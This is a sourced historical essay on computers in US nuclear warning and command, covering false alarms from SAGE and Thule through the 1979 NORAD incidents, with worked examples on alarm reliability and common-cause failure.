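# Computers and automation in nuclear warning and command since the 1950s, and their lessons for artificial intelligence

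## How nuclear warning works and why false alarms are hard to avoid

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, computers, communication links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Computers became part of it in the 1950s, when the United States connected radars to some of the first digital computers to track Soviet bombers. Today computers process satellite and radar data, run officers' displays, calculate where missiles will land and compose the coded orders sent to launch crews. Far more is public about the American system than about any other. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in it.

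That system has to meet two demands, which American officials shorten to "always/never". The weapons must always fire when the president orders it, and never by accident or without that order. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US secretary of defense, called these demands positive and negative control in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985). Warning systems face a similar conflict because they can make two kinds of error. They can raise a false alarm by reporting an attack that is not happening, or they can miss a real attack. Designers can usually make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common.

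### From sensor to launch order

Early warning means detecting missile launches before the warheads arrive. It begins with satellites that carry infrared telescopes, because the first sign of a long-range missile is heat. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, described how the American Defense Support Program satellites work. Each satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the earth. Each detector measures the brightness of a patch roughly a kilometre square. A digital filter removes the part of the picture that varies slowly, and the electronics check whether what remains exceeds a fixed threshold. The satellite sends every signal above the threshold to the ground, whether or not it comes from a missile. A comparison with the sweeps ten seconds earlier and later then removes most of the false signals, because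 a missile usually moves into another square in that time, while a sunlit cloud does not.

Radars detect a missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon, and can then follow it through the middle of its flight. The main American ones are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, divides the warning process into four steps. Surveillance is the initial detection, and correlation combines data from different sensors with intelligence. In the warning step, officers read automated displays and talk to the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. Assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and space defence command in Colorado, makes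 this judgement.

Software screens the data first and automatically generates an alert when they cross preset limits, for example by showing a strong heat signature or a ballistic track, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). People then have to decide whether to believe the alert. The warning team in Colorado had three minutes to do this, according to a radio report with the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (Welna, 2017).

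If the alarm is not dismissed, a series of conference calls begins. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists one to assess the warning data, another to confirm the launches and coordinate a response, and a last one to oversee sending the orders, each with a script. The calls connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service explains that only the president may order nuclear use, and that the president needs nobody's agreement. An aide carries a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president picks one, or asks for an alternative if there is time, and proves their identity with codes from a card.

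A team of about two dozen is always on duty at the Pentagon centre, according to Inkstick's *Presidents do have limits on nuclear use but need more*. The centre turns the decision into a short encrypted order called an Emergency Action Message. The message goes out by several routes at once, including satellite links and aircraft that trail antennas several miles long to reach submerged submarines. Crews check it against sealed codes they already hold, and no one person can complete the launch. After launch, bombers can still turn back but missiles cannot.

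### How few minutes remain

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the American coast would take about half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Carter put the time at ten minutes for a submarine just offshore. Decision time is the part of the flight between a credible warning and the last moment when a leader's order could still be carried out.

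Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The atmosphere hides a rising missile from the satellite for about a minute, and the team in Colorado takes three. The Pentagon then needs about a minute to execute the order, and land-based missiles fire in about two, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper and not the strongest source on this subject. These steps leave roughly eight minutes of a 15-minute flight, or three of Carter's ten minutes, and that time must also cover finding the president and explaining the options. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, quotes a memoir in which Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, allowed "three to seven minutes" for the president's decision. None of these figures is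 official, but they agree fairly well.

The deadline matters only if the leader wants to launch missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land, a policy known as launch on warning. The policy appeals because an attacker can target missiles in fixed silos in advance, and launching them in time keeps them from being destroyed there.

Writers use the terms loosely, as the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* points out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, uses "launch under attack" for a launch after warning but before any detonation. Hays uses it for a launch after the first detonations, and calls the earlier launch "launch on tactical warning". Hays's remaining option is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate afterwards, which submarines at sea make possible because an attacker cannot easily find them.

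People have long disagreed about whether a state should keep the option of launching on warning. Critics point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the president may always choose to wait, that nobody would read one ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The defenders are right that the option does not compel anyone to launch, but their argument depends on the signal looking ambiguous. A computer fault can produce a very clear picture of an attack that does not exist.

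The dispute bears on crisis stability, in which neither side in a crisis gains, or thinks it gains, by striking first. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* explains how doubts about the command system undermine this stability. Because the system might not work after an attack, retaliation might be weak or never come, so a side could reason that striking first would leave it ahead. Launch on warning removes part of that advantage, and in doing so makes peace depend on the warning being correct.

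### Why designers cannot simply remove the false alarms

If engineers set the satellite's detection threshold low, reflected sunlight will cross it, but if they set it high, the plume of a dim or distant missile may not. The choice of infrared wavelength involves a similar trade-off. The Defense Support Program's detectors use wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most of the sunlight reflected by clouds and sea. It also blocks the missile's infrared light until the missile has climbed to 10 or 15 kilometres. Forden and colleagues estimate that this delays detection by about one minute in a flight of 25 or 30 minutes.

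How high designers can set the threshold depends on the kind of attack they fear. Even a crude sensor is likely to detect a salvo of hundreds of missiles. Russian experts have said that their country's doctrine requires detecting a massive attack before a launch on warning. If so, a system that misses a single missile would still be adequate. Some Western analysts doubt that the doctrine is so restrictive.

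The same trade-off applies to people as to sensors. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper in decision analysis, models an analyst who has seen some signals of an attack and must either alert the leader now or wait to learn more. Waiting reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to respond if the attack is real.

Independent confirmation partly solves this problem by requiring two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles to agree before an attack is believed. An infrared telescope registers heat and a radar registers echoes, so sunlight that causes a false reading in the telescope should not affect the radar. Sources differ on how strict the American rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense says only that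 two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation". Hays thinks that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. The less strict version seems more plausible, if only because there is so little time. By the National Security Archive's figures, American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack and the radars of the early 1960s about 15. Waiting for the radar used up 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave almost no time to respond to a missile from a submarine close to the coast.

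The rule also fails when a single fault makes both channels wrong at once, which is called a common-cause failure. A satellite and a radar are very different instruments, but their data may run through the same computer, communications link or display. The false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers behind the sensors, and officers dismissed them after finding that the sensors themselves showed no attack. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, told the president that a different, unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alarm.

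### A worked example with invented numbers

How much an alarm should change a commander's mind depends on the quality of the sensor and on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines the two. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm a year, which is a chance of 1/365, or about 0.27%, on any given day. Let *p* be the chance of an attack that day. Then

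$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p+\frac{1}{365}(1-p)}$$

In calm times, let *p* be one in a million. The formula then gives about a 0.04% chance that an alarm is real, even though the sensor is 99% reliable. The chance is this low because a real attack, at one in a million per day, comes about once in 2,700 years, while a false alarm comes every year, so only about one alarm in 2,700 is real.

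If a crisis raises *p* to one in a thousand, the same alarm from the same sensor implies about a 27% probability of an attack.

Add a second sensor of the same quality whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first. If it also gives an alarm that day, the probability rises to about 12% in calm times and 99% in the crisis. If it stays silent in the crisis, 27% falls to about 0.4%. (The silence has to come from a working sensor. A broken one is silent too, and tells the commander nothing.)

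| What the sensors show | Calm: 1 in 1,000,000 per day | Crisis: 1 in 1,000 per day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, alarm | 0.04% | 27% |
| Two independent sensors, both alarm | 12% | 99% |
| Two independent sensors, one alarm, one silent | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| Both alarm, but 1 false alarm in 10 comes from a shared fault | 0.3% | 78% |
| Both alarm, but the second only repeats the first | 0.04% | 27% |

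The last two rows show the effect of common-cause failure. If both sensors share one fault, so that any false alarm in one appears in the other, the second alarm adds no information and the probability of a real attack stays at 27%, as it was after the first. If a shared fault causes only one false alarm in ten, the chance that two agreeing alarms are wrong in the crisis rises from under 1% to 22%. A commander who believes the sensors are independent will still put the probability of a real attack at 99%.

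Raising a sensor's threshold makes its alarms more reliable but causes it to miss more attacks. Suppose that engineers raise the single sensor's threshold until it gives a false alarm only once in ten years, and that it then misses 10% of attacks instead of 1%. An alarm during the crisis would have about a 77% chance of signaling a real attack, up from 27%.

The weak point of the calculation is *p*, because nobody has data on how often nuclear attacks follow from crises. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) applied this method to American warning signals in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* and warned that the evidence for such probabilities may be thin and the figures "fuzzy". A leader who badly misjudges the other side's intentions can put *p* at one in a thousand when it is really one in a million, and will then take an alarm to mean a 27% chance of attack when the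 chance is 0.04%. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, describes launch under attack as an option for when sensor data indicate "medium or high confidence" of a threat. It also matters what officers mean by confidence, because in calm times they can be highly confident that a sensor is working while an attack remains very unlikely.

### Where automation can enter

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, splits any American decision on nuclear use into assessing the situation, developing and evaluating courses of action, and directing the force. Automation can therefore be used for detection, advice and execution, and Saltini and colleagues find that some is already used for all three.

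During detection, programs filter the sensor data, compare them with thresholds and combine them into a picture of the threat. The programs determine what officers see, and a mistake can produce a false alarm or a missed attack. Officers can still catch a false alarm by checking the raw data, but they have no reason to check when the programs miss an attack.

When software is used for advice, it calculates where and when the missiles will land, lists the available responses and simulates their consequences. A program that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides is called a decision aid. The particular risk of decision aids is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and a leader with eight minutes to decide has little time to check it.

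At the execution stage, American software composes the authenticated launch message once a person has decided to launch. This arrangement keeps a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot act until a person approves. Loosening it would save minutes and would let a command system strike back even after its leaders were dead. For these reasons, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation, in the 1980s.

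## 1950 to 1969: the first computers in air defence, missile warning and war planning

The first digital computers in nuclear command tracked aircraft. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to design a network, later named the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), that would track Soviet bombers approaching North America and guide fighters and missiles to intercept them. The first SAGE centre opened in 1958 and the last in December 1961, by which time Soviet missiles were overtaking bombers as the main threat.

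### SAGE and its operators

Radars at many sites turned their echoes into digital data and sent them over telephone lines to a SAGE centre. The computer there joined successive echoes into tracks, one for each aircraft. It then worked out where an interceptor would have to fly to meet the target and sent the interceptor steering commands by radio. Les Earnest, an engineer on the project, wrote in *SAGE-BOMARC risks* (1989) that the computer's vacuum tubes covered an area about the size of a football field, and that its memory, 256 kilobytes in today's terms, was larger than that of any earlier computer. Each centre had two of these computers, so that one could run while the other was under maintenance or followed along, ready to take over.

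Upstairs, officers sat at about 50 consoles that showed the tracks on a map. To assign a fighter to a bomber, an officer pointed a pistol-grip light gun at the target on the screen. The computer drew the display and did the geometric calculations, while officers chose the targets and weapons.

Earnest thought the technology worked rather well, but that SAGE "would have worked only in peacetime". Attacking bombers would have jammed the radars, removing the range information and blurring the bearings that the tracking programs needed. MIT had recommended underground centres far from cities and bases. The Pentagon chose windowless concrete buildings above ground because they were cheaper. The Air Force put many of them on Strategic Air Command (SAC) bases because, according to Earnest, SAC had the best officers' clubs. SAC ran the nuclear bombers, so its bases were certain to be targets.

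The story about the clubs relies on Earnest's recollection thirty years later, but documents support the complaint about concrete. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon, records that the Air Force approved a plan for hardened centres in February 1959. The Pentagon cut the planned number from ten to seven, and the Air Force cancelled them all in March 1960. The history also quotes another historian's remark that SAGE was finished about when plans to keep fighting after its destruction "became solid".

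SAGE never faced a real attack. NORAD's commander planned a first live test of the whole continental defence for September 1959. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a new commander cancelled it days beforehand and that participants were advised to destroy all their records.

Phil Bagley, who also helped to design SAGE, read Earnest's account and replied that such systems exist to create the illusion that their sponsor is doing its job, but that SAGE had at least taught IBM and many programmers their trade. Earnest rejected this, writing that engineers who knew the system could not work had an ethical duty to tell the sponsor, but "they (we)" had kept up the myth instead.

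### Two faults in the BOMARC missile

SAGE also controlled the BOMARC, an anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. When a launch command from SAGE arrived by telephone line, the roof of the missile's shelter rolled back and the missile rose upright. If it had received a complete set of guidance commands by then, it took off.

Boeing's engineers had added a test mode that fed the missile artificial launch commands, so that technicians could check its electronics without the missile rising or firing. Between 1956 and 1960, Earnest's group reviewed how each part of the system handled launch commands, and one of the engineers noticed that the missile's electronics still held the artificial commands after a test ended. If someone turned the switch from "test" back to "operate" without first resetting each missile separately, every missile under test would rise and launch at once.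 Boeing changed the design soon after hearing of the fault. Earnest does not record how long the fault had been there, but the review found it before it caused an accident.

Earnest's group found another fault while preparing a case that the missile was safe enough for nuclear warheads. Each site had two telephone lines on different routes, and a switching box changed to the spare if the main line failed. If both failed, the box stayed connected to the dead spare, and the amplifiers turned the noise on that line into a stream of random bits. The group calculated that these bits would form a "fire" command in a little over two minutes on average. The missile would then rise into launch position, but it would almost certainly not launch, because noise was very unlikely to produce the rest of the guidance commands in time.

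A couple of weeks after Earnest's report came out, both lines failed at a site that he places in Maryland, near Washington, and a missile rose, began its launch sequence and aborted. Earnest may have the place wrong, since the usual lists of BOMARC bases include none in Maryland and the closest to Washington was at Langley in Virginia. The remedy was to disconnect the missile when both lines were bad. The designers had provided a spare line for reliability but had not considered what the equipment would do if both lines failed.

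### The moon over Thule, October 1960

SAGE was no help against ballistic missiles. The Air Force proposed radars to detect them in 1955 but shelved the plan after seeing an estimate of $1.3 billion. The launch of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 revived the idea within weeks, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, would have sites at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England.

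The main antennas at Thule were fixed reflectors 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each sent out two flat fans of radio pulses, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and each crossing gave a position. Because a missile coasts along a predictable curve once its engines stop, the computer could use these positions to estimate where it would land, to within about 300 miles. NORAD's displays in Colorado showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact and an alarm level. The system was expected to give at least 15 minutes' warning.

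The original design also included steerable dishes at Thule that could track a single object, partly to reduce false alarms. A spending ceiling delayed them, and Thule began operating on 1 October 1960 without any. It got its first in July 1961.

The false alarm came on 5 October 1960, when the moon rose into the area that the Thule antennas covered and reflected their pulses back. A radar measures distance by timing the echo. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, roughly the antennas' intended range, takes about three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent dozens more pulses. The usual explanation, which fits how pulse radars work, is that the equipment matched each echo to the latest pulse, so the moon appeared to be a few thousand kilometres away, within the range expected for missiles.

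NORAD's display went to alarm level five, then the highest. It showed something crossing the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, something crossing the upper one. No impact predictions followed, so the officers treated the alarm as false. SAC did the same, according to Wainstein and colleagues. The 20-minute gap alone would have shown that the alarm was false, since missiles on a 15-minute warning would have landed before the moon reached the upper fan.

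Later retellings are more dramatic. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, a figure that does not appear in Ray's account. Time described a television re-creation with more than a hundred objects on the screens, while a Washington newspaper of 1962 mentioned a signal of one missile. The best-known detail is that the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, who was in charge at NORAD that day, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. This detail appeared early, in the Hungarian-American newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), within about a year of the alarm. Khrushchev was indeed in New York, at the United Nations. Slemon's question was a good one because Khrushchev's location bears on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, and radar could not provide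 that information.

It is less clear how long the doubt lasted. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an argument against automatic launch on warning, Thompson writes that the checking took 15 to 20 minutes. If that is right, the officers became sure of their answer at about the time real warheads would have arrived.

### The dead lines of 1961

SAC depended on NORAD for radar data. It had wanted missile data directly from the BMEWS sites, but Air Force headquarters refused and routed the data through NORAD in Colorado. That decision probably explains why a later breakdown looked so alarming.

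*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a report in the Washington Star, describes an alert at SAC's underground headquarters in Nebraska during the Berlin crisis. At five o'clock one morning in late 1961, lights there indicated that something had gone wrong with BMEWS. An attacker might begin by destroying the radars, so the duty officers called NORAD to check and found those lines dead too. In theory, so many duplicate circuits could not all fail together. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered the alert bombers to their runways with hydrogen bombs aboard.

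The lines came back just over four minutes after the break, before anyone had diagnosed the fault, and the officers could hear that Colorado and the radars were unharmed. SAC let the bombers carry on to the runways as a precaution, and half the force was in position 12½ minutes after the order.

Engineers then found that the lines meant to back each other up all ran through one point, where the trouble had occurred. Later accounts date the incident to 24 November and blame an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. The officers were right that several independent lines would almost never fail at once by accident, but these lines were open to a common-cause failure because a fault at the shared point could cut them all.

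Fryklund's Pentagon sources wanted readers to know that the safeguards had worked, and their claim was reasonable. General Power had moved the bombers without launching them, and even after take-off they would have turned back unless they received a further order. But the incident also showed that SAC would treat silence as a possible sign of attack, so a broken relay could now set off a nuclear alert.

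### A test tape during the Cuban missile crisis

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, all its large warning radars faced north. The Air Force hurriedly turned a few other radars towards the island, including a tracking radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, that its makers had used for development work.

Shortly before nine on the morning of 28 October, Moorestown reported to NORAD that a missile had been launched from Cuba and would hit the area of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD passed the warning on. Only after 9:02 had passed without an explosion did the staff work out what had happened. Someone at the site had been running a test tape that simulated a missile from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had mistaken the two together for an attack.

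The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed the episode from military records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), as part of a wider argument about accidents in complex organisations. Until then hardly anyone outside the military had known of it. The software worked as designed and simulated a convincing missile, but the site had no reliable way to keep practice data apart from live data when both were in use on the same equipment. The operators found the error themselves, but only after the simulated missile would have reached Florida. The false report came on the morning that Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba, and if NORAD's commanders had believed it, they would have had perhaps a few minutes to act.

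### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 all three BMEWS sites suffered heavy radio interference at once. Commanders regarded jamming the warning radars as a potential act of war, since an attacker would have good reason to jam them before attacking.

Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, traced the interference to the sun, where a series of flares had produced one of the strongest solar radio bursts ever recorded. Nobody was measuring the sun at 440 megahertz, the radars' frequency, but observers recorded extreme levels at frequencies above and below it. The sun was low in the sky and visible from all three sites, and the radar at Thule was pointing almost straight at it. The sites were thousands of miles apart, but the distance gave no protection because the same source affected them all.

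The Air Force had started a solar forecasting office two years earlier, with one forecaster and one observer, and had since moved it into NORAD's complex. When the command post asked whether anything was going on, the forecaster Lee Snyder recalled answering, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. The forecasters pointed out that all three sites were in sunlight, and the interference faded as the sun's emissions did. National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* reports that Al Buckles, SAC's duty controller, remembered concluding after about ten minutes that the sun was the cause, when he had less than 30 minutes to decide.

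It is unclear how close this came to war. Knipp and colleagues conclude that crews readied bombers for take-off but did not launch them, and argue that a launch would have been especially dangerous because the same storm was disrupting the radio links needed to call the aircraft back. Their evidence about the bombers comes largely from participants' memories and online tributes to the forecasters' late commander. They think the matter reached the "highest levels of government", but in Buckles's account nobody telephoned the president. CBS News remarked that it was not quite a last-moment rescue like those in thrillers, which seems fair. It is better established that the forecasters quickly gave the commanders a harmless explanation that the commanders could check.

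### SIOP-62 and the arithmetic of damage

In the 1950s SAC, the Navy and the regional commanders each drew up their own target lists, which overlapped. In 1960 the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, set up a joint staff to write a single plan. It worked at SAC's headquarters, which already had the experienced planners and the computers for the job. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, called SIOP-62 after the fiscal year 1962, took effect in April 1961. Under this plan the United States would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against roughly 1,000 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe if it had time to prepare.

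To decide how many weapons to assign to a target, planners estimated the chance that one weapon would destroy it. In the form that later became standard, this figure, the damage expectancy, is a product of four probabilities:

$$DE = P_{\text{survive}} \times P_{\text{work}} \times P_{\text{penetrate}} \times P_{\text{damage}}$$

The bomber or missile has to survive until launch, work properly and get through the enemy's defences, and the explosion then has to do the required damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.9. None of them looks bad, but their product is 0.486, so a single weapon fails more often than it succeeds. If *n* weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one destroys the target is

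$$1-(1-DE)^n$$

Two weapons then give 74%, three give 86% and four give 93%. A goal of 90% therefore takes four weapons, and a goal of 97% takes six.

The planners wanted a probability of around 90% or more of achieving their damage goals on important targets, and they counted damage from blast but not from fire or fallout. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan describes how George Rathjens, a scientist sent by the White House to examine the plan, found a Soviet city comparable to Hiroshima and asked what the plan assigned to it. It assigned one 4.5-megaton bomb, and three 1.1-megaton bombs in case the first failed. Together they had several hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

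The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs were largely guesses, since nobody had flown a bomber through Soviet air defences in wartime. If each of the four invented estimates were five points lower, meeting the 90% goal would take five weapons per target instead of four, or a thousand more weapons for a thousand targets.

The formula for several weapons also assumes that they fail independently. If all four bombers share one airfield, a single strike can destroy them all. The combined chance then falls from 93% to 86%, and adding more bombers at that airfield cannot raise it above 90%. War planners, like warning officers, had to allow for failures with a common cause.

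A president could not easily change the plan in a crisis. The staff had spent months coordinating routes and timings so that one weapon's explosion would not destroy the next aircraft, and crews trained for targets assigned in advance. Removing a country or a class of targets meant reworking many other strikes. The plan's options differed mostly in how many hours the forces had had to prepare, and they left the president little choice of whom to attack. The United States would have attacked China even if China had taken no part in the war. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Kennedy in September 1961 that the planners had designed the plan to be carried out as a whole.

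Faster computers alone would not have fixed this. SAC's headquarters also acquired an intelligence database, which ran on an IBM computer with about 30 tape drives, and Earnest watched it fail. Entering and correcting the data took several days, so the answers were always out of date, and the sergeant on duty usually knew them already. After some months the staff realised that nobody was querying the database. Senior officers ordered each duty officer to make at least two queries per shift, and a later count found exactly two per shift.

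### What the designers changed

At Thule, engineers blocked echoes from the moon from reaching the computer, but false alarms continued from other causes. Passing vehicles and test equipment produced electrical noise that looked like objects in a single radar fan, so the staff fitted suppressors to the vehicles and used the test equipment only inside screened rooms. Satellites and their debris were harder to dismiss because they crossed both fans, as a missile would. A modification in July 1961 dealt with them. In each case the engineers removed a cause they had already encountered, although the Air Force had originally required a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere in advance.

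After the 1961 failure, engineers separated the lines that had met at one point. Another project of the period, the Bomb Alarm System, could help explain why a line had gone dead. Wainstein and colleagues write that it used optical sensors to detect and locate nuclear explosions. If sensors near a silent radar detected no flash, that would suggest a broken cable rather than an attack.

The solar storm led the Air Force to add forecasters for the upper atmosphere within months, and by 1969 they were working around the clock. They could explain solar interference but not prevent it. Knipp and colleagues note that in July 2002 a flare made an American warning radar show "multiple inbounds" just after the forecasters had issued a warning. Test data remained a weak point for longer, and in 1979 a simulated attack again reached NORAD's live displays.

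Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had the war plan rewritten, and from 1962 a president could choose between broad classes of target and hold back strikes on particular countries or capitals. Wainstein and colleagues found that the warning system could not provide the information needed to make those choices. In exercises during the 1960s, leaders had to decide on retaliation knowing little more than that some number of warheads were on their way and roughly when and where they would land. They could not tell whether the attacker had spared cities, so they had little basis for sparing cities in return.

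The Air Force therefore wanted sensors that worked differently from BMEWS and gave more information. One network, in service from 1968, bounced radio signals between the upper atmosphere and the ground across the Soviet Union and China, and detected the disturbance caused by a missile's exhaust. In trials in 1966 and 1967, it detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, each within five to seven minutes. The Air Force had higher hopes for the infrared satellites, which were expected to give earlier warning and a better idea of an attacker's targets. The first operational one reached orbit in 1971.

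## 1970 to 1980: networked computers and the false alarms at NORAD

In 1972, a year after the first infrared warning satellite reached orbit, NORAD began linking the satellites and radars into one computer network, run from its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain. From then on, a fault in one of NORAD's machines could make a false attack appear on screens in Nebraska and Washington within seconds. This happened several times in 1979 and 1980. Declassified memos between the officials who dealt with the alarms contradict some of the best-known stories about them.

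### A network built on the wrong computers

By the end of the decade, four command posts shared the warning data: NORAD, SAC in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the data reached them. The satellites and the new PAVE PAWS radars, which watched for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data straight to all four posts. NORAD's computers analysed the same data and sent out their own version, so an officer at SAC could compare two displays. The other radars, including BMEWS, still reported only to NORAD.

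NORAD's computer system, the 427M, had 84 machines and more than ten million program instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. One part of the system handled messages to and from the outside, another processed warnings, and a third tracked objects in space. The auditors thought the message-handling part was the most critical because it controlled all communications.

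The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose most of these machines for NORAD when they decided in 1970 that it should use the standard computers of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS, pronounced "Wimmex"), the network meant to give the president and commanders around the world up-to-date information. According to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), Honeywell had designed these computers in the mid-1960s mainly for batch processing. A batch machine works through a queue of jobs and delivers each result when it is ready, which suits a payroll, but a warning system has to respond as soon as data arrive. NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, on making the standard programs do this. It also put off 49 planned warning functions for lack of computer capacity, and tracked most of the 4,000 or more objects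 in orbit less accurately than it had intended.

WWMCCS worked badly. In a 1977 exercise that connected several regional commands, the figure usually quoted is that only about 38% of attempts to send a message succeeded. According to the newspaper story *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, officials told reporters in 1981 that the system had failed in every military crisis of the previous ten years. "Every" may be an exaggeration, but the auditors at NORAD also found the standard equipment inadequate.

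The project's management made things worse, with eight contractors answering to four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD. The GAO told Congress in 1981 that the Air Force had accepted the system in September 1979 although it was deficient. The first of the well-documented false alarms came a few weeks after the Air Force accepted it.

### How often officers had to confer

When a sensor reported something odd, the duty officers at the four posts discussed it in a Missile Display Conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and took the first steps to protect bombers and command aircraft. The highest level, a Missile Attack Conference, included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences at each level.

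| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | 0 | 0 |

The 147 conferences about possible threats are a better measure of false alarms than the 3,703 routine conferences, all of which some later writers have counted as false alarms. Officers held the routine conferences about things that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, such as a natural source of heat or a change in a sensor's setup. They held a conference about a possible threat roughly every four days, and the rate rose from 1.5 a week in 1979 to 2.7 a week in the first half of 1980.

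Computer faults were a separate, rarer problem. NORAD's spokesmen thought that a computer sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of these errors before June 1980.

Figures for earlier years are harder to interpret. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Carter in March 1978 that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. Three months later Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, reported that a computer error at a radar in North Dakota had caused the year's third Threat Assessment Conference (Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*). It seems more likely that the two men were counting different things than that false alarms had suddenly become more common, since a real Soviet test launch could also lead to a conference.

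### Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre connected Odom to a threat conference after a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, reported a missile from a submarine. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer was supposed to start a "NUCFLASH" call to Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and considered doing so. The officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom mentions no movement of forces.

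*Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), a National Security Archive summary, places the supposed launch off the Oregon coast, but Odom's memo gives that area as the predicted point of impact, 150 nautical miles out to sea, which would have been a strange target for a surprise attack.

Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The word "confidence" was part of the trouble, because NORAD assessed separately whether its equipment was working and whether an attack was under way, and a listener woken at four in the morning could easily mistake the first assessment for the second. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence when it was correctly following a piece of debris falling out of orbit.

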